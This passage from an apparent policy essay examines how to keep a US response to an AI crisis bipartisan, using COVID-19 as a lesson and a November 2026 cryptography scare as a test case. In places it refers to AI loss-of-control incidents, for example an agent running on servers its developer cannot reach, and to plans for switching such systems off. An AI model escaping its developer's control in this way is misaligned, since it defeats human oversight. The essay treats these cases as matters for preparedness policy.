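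Democrats could easily blame the technology companies and a president who had championed them. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans in power would find it much harder to turn against AI, because that would break up their alliance of technology investors and Trump's populist supporters. Unions are also divided. According to Gage's September edition, construction unions want the jobs that data centres bring, while teachers' unions have funded one of the AI Populists' campaign groups.

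The first job losses would also fall unevenly between the parties. College graduates hold most office jobs and lean Democratic, so Democrats might feel the crisis first, as Democratic cities did in spring 2020. Republicans in other occupations could reasonably say they saw no emergency where they lived.

Leaders would then argue over whether AI was to blame. No test can show that AI caused an accountant's layoff, the way a COVID-19 test could show that a patient had the virus. Jedlička argues that the real cause of such layoffs matters less politically than whom the public blames. Employers' explanations would be unreliable, because a company that overhired or lost customers has good reason to tell investors that AI is allowing it to cut staff.

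## Proposals for keeping an AI emergency response cross-party

Published plans for AI emergencies mostly cover how agencies and companies should detect a dangerous system, whom they should tell and who is allowed to switch it off. They give less attention to whether both parties' supporters would still accept the response a month later, which was the harder problem in 2020. Some of these plans might still help maintain that acceptance. Other proposals come from AI safety advocates who worry specifically about politicization.

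### Thresholds agreed in advance

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation rules and rehearse them.

The Future Society, a nonprofit, notes that California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but that no federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could write one. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss any new laws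 or rules at its first meeting.

If leaders agreed on a threshold early, they would be committed before they knew which party it would embarrass. School districts had no such agreement in summer 2020, and their reopening plans followed Trump's vote share more closely than they followed infections.

But writing thresholds down was not enough in 2020, when Trump undercut the White House's criteria for reopening a day after they came out. An AI threshold would probably need to be in a statute, or at least in a document that leaders of both parties had signed. The text would also have to specify who decides whether a system has crossed the threshold. Even with a threshold that sounds as precise as "an AI agent is running on servers its developer cannot reach," the developer might dispute for days that this had happened and be the only one with the records.

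Rehearsing an emergency may help keep the response cross-party. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes emergency exercises in its criteria for rating how prepared authorities are. An exercise for civil servants alone would not test for what went wrong in 2020, when the president contradicted his own agencies. The Future Society already includes congressional staff when it tests how well existing laws would work in an emergency.

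### Emergency powers that expire

Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to end one over a veto. In 2019 the Republican senator Mike Lee proposed a bill under which an emergency would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. House members from both parties later sponsored versions of the bill. Pennsylvania similarly limits a governor's emergency declarations to 21 days. An order suspending an AI model could also lapse unless lawmakers approved it.

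Federal guidance in spring 2020 was meant to last 15 days but lasted more than six weeks, which supports giving emergency measures a firm end date. People might have trusted the date more if changing it had required a public vote.

Canada's Emergencies Act already has most of these protections. A public order emergency lapses after 30 days unless Parliament extends it, Parliament must vote on the declaration, and an inquiry must follow. When Justin Trudeau's government used the Act against the trucker protests in February 2022, the House of Commons approved by 185 votes to 151, with the Liberals and the NDP in favour and the Conservatives against. The government ended the emergency two days later, yet Canadians still disagree about it by party. An expiry rule can limit how long a mistake lasts without producing agreement, and the vote makes every legislator take a side in public. The rule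 is probably still worth having, because politicians who can vote an order down in three weeks have less reason to tell people to disobey it now.

### Public statements that admit uncertainty

Chatham House (2026), a British foreign policy institute, recommends planning how to frame an AI crisis so as to build public understanding and political support without causing panic. Preparing messages is sensible, but choosing them to win support is risky, as Anthony Fauci's changing estimates of the herd immunity threshold showed.

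A safer rule would be to attach a confidence level to each claim and say what would change the advice. In February 2020 the surgeon general could have said that the advice against masks would change if people without symptoms turned out to be spreading the virus. The reversal in April would then have looked consistent with the earlier advice. This candour might reduce compliance at first, as Michael Bang Petersen's vaccine experiments suggest, and opponents can quote the stated doubts as a reason to do nothing.

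### Experts whom both parties trust

Some AI safety advocates propose forums in which experts, often with ordinary citizens, work through a question before the parties take sides. They also want experts of different politics to issue joint statements, and experts to give early interviews to both left-leaning and right-leaning journalists. One of their models is the response to ozone depletion, where the evidence of damage was clear and industry helped work out the solution. In 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited the chemicals responsible.

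In a seven-country experiment by Flores, Cole and colleagues, experts' proposals divided people less than politicians' did, which supports relying on a trusted expert body. But such a body needs protection from the administration in office, as Kennedy's dismissal of the CDC's vaccine advisers showed. The think tank CNAS (2025) wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to lead federal work on AI risks. The center has relevant expertise, but it answers to the president.

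Leaders of both parties in Congress could instead appoint members for fixed terms. Those members might deadlock, as the Federal Election Commission often does. No party may hold more than three of the commission's six seats, and most of its decisions need four votes. An advisory panel could avoid deadlock by publishing its disagreements instead of voting on them. That would have been a better way to handle the Great Barrington Declaration in October 2020 than a private email calling for a "take down".

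The same advocates want AI companies to report incidents confidentially to a shared database, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots use that system to report their own mistakes to NASA and usually avoid penalties for honest ones. If experts at every company knew the same facts, rival companies would find it harder to give the two parties conflicting accounts.

The White House task force is also building a reporting system, but its tone is harsher. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders as warning that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". Threats may get large breaches reported, but leniency probably brings in more reports of near misses. Neither system would help voters much if the reports stayed secret. NASA publishes pilots' reports with the names removed, and an AI database could do the same.

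### Early joint endorsement, and developers before the public

The advocates also recommend annual briefings for politicians of both parties, so that AI safety does not become identified with any one group. A few senators already work across party lines on AI. In October 2026 the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds jointly asked the task force for federal standards, independent testing and audits, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They wrote again in November about cyberattacks, according to Greig and Smalley's *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (2026).

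Canada's parties agreed early on distancing, and their supporters behaved similarly. American experiments with vaccine endorsements suggest that Republican leaders can persuade some Republicans, at least if they speak early. The American parties also agreed early, in March 2020, but only on the first response. When leaders endorse a measure in an AI crisis, they would do better to endorse its review date and the conditions for ending it at the same time.

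The parties would also find it easier to agree on rules for developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for such a law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that these include independent audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or release. These measures would not directly take away anything voters already use, so they would avoid the burden that made stay-at-home orders lose Republican support.

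The plan has still met a "chilly reception" outside Amodei's company, Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. His objection is fair when applied to audits, but lawmakers could partly address it by tying duties to a developer's size, as the FRONTIER Act would. A more basic limit is that rules for developers help only while developers can still stop the harm.

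### The cryptography scare of November 2026

A recent scare was a mild test of several of these ideas. Unreleased Claude models at Anthropic found a new attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption standards meant to resist future quantum computers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic shares drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government |
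| 28 November | The Guardian reports that AI companies hold significant unpublished findings on cryptography |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its papers, and a panel of cryptographers publishes an assessment |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) urges faster encryption upgrades because of separate discoveries about encryption now in use |
| 3 December | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says it remains confident in the new standards |
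| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic say they independently found weaknesses in some current encryption, with no immediate threat |

The panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), has 21 members from universities and industry, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Its announcement came amid the rumours, and it could answer quickly in public only because several members had already had the drafts for two weeks.

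CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is a good model for a public statement. It explains that the attack matters mostly in theory. If designers strengthened the standards by enlarging each structured block of the lattice, the computation needed for a quantum attack would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. Against even their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, and older attacks need less computation. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and says the key question is whether the improvements will make the systems people actually use easier to break. In the meantime, it advises continuing the move to the new standards.

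The government's messages were less clear. The NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was.

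No party dispute seems to have arisen by 6 December. Even Raw Story, a left-wing outlet, treated the Trump administration's warning as real news in *'Take this seriously'* (2026).

This was an easy case, however. Nobody asked voters to give anything up, since companies and agencies do most of the work of replacing encryption. The government had chosen the remedy years earlier, and eight large technology companies supported it. Republicans heard the warning from their own president's administration, and Democrats had no reason to oppose an upgrade. The scare made Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fall sharply, but the losses did not lead investors to demand anything that either party could take up.

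A dispute could still arise. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration privately asked AI companies to pause work on breaking encryption, and that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models. VandeHei calls this smart and proactive, and secrecy may have kept dangerous methods from China. But a secret limit has no published threshold, expiry date or vote. Democrats will run the congressional committees from January and may ask which models the administration held back, and why.

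Even the wording could divide people. In September, Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so NIST (2026) wrote of advances in "SI". If Democrats keep saying "AI", the abbreviation might become a sign of party identity.

### Objections to the cross-party approach

Preparing for a crisis can start arguments before the crisis begins. In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners ran Event 201, an exercise simulating a coronavirus pandemic. Within months, conspiracy theorists were citing it as proof that someone had planned the real one. A public drill for shutting down AI could prompt similar claims.

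The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones distinguish between issues that a small circle of officials and interest groups handles quietly and issues that the parties fight over publicly. On their account, advocates should keep AI safety technical and dull for as long as possible. That advice was better before Trump's "hoax" posts, because advocates have less to lose by preparing openly now that a president has attacked the subject in public.

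A second worry is that measures both parties can accept may be too weak. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. By early December, VandeHei and Allen saw no new laws and no real enforcement.

Two weeks before the accord, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, had organized a letter asking the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so a broad coalition can make strong demands. But those groups didn't have to win 60 Senate votes. Idaho's legislators reached agreement on court software by dropping the requirement to prove it unbiased. Some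 AI safety advocates now recommend keeping a polite distance from people who work on AI bias, to avoid looking like part of the left. That may well preserve some Republican support, but it would leave people harmed by biased systems worse off.

Other advocates would rather fight than seek cross-party agreement. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that some lawmakers responded to Amodei's September essay by demanding liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. A party can sometimes win this way. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 with no Republican votes and survived a Republican repeal attempt in 2017, partly because millions of people would have lost their health insurance. But few people would know that they had benefited from a rule that prevented an AI disaster.

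Biden's order on AI safety and his vaccine rule for large employers are closer precedents, and neither survived. A statute would be harder to undo, but Democrats can't pass one alone. If an AI crisis comes before January 2029, they will also need the Trump administration to carry out the response.
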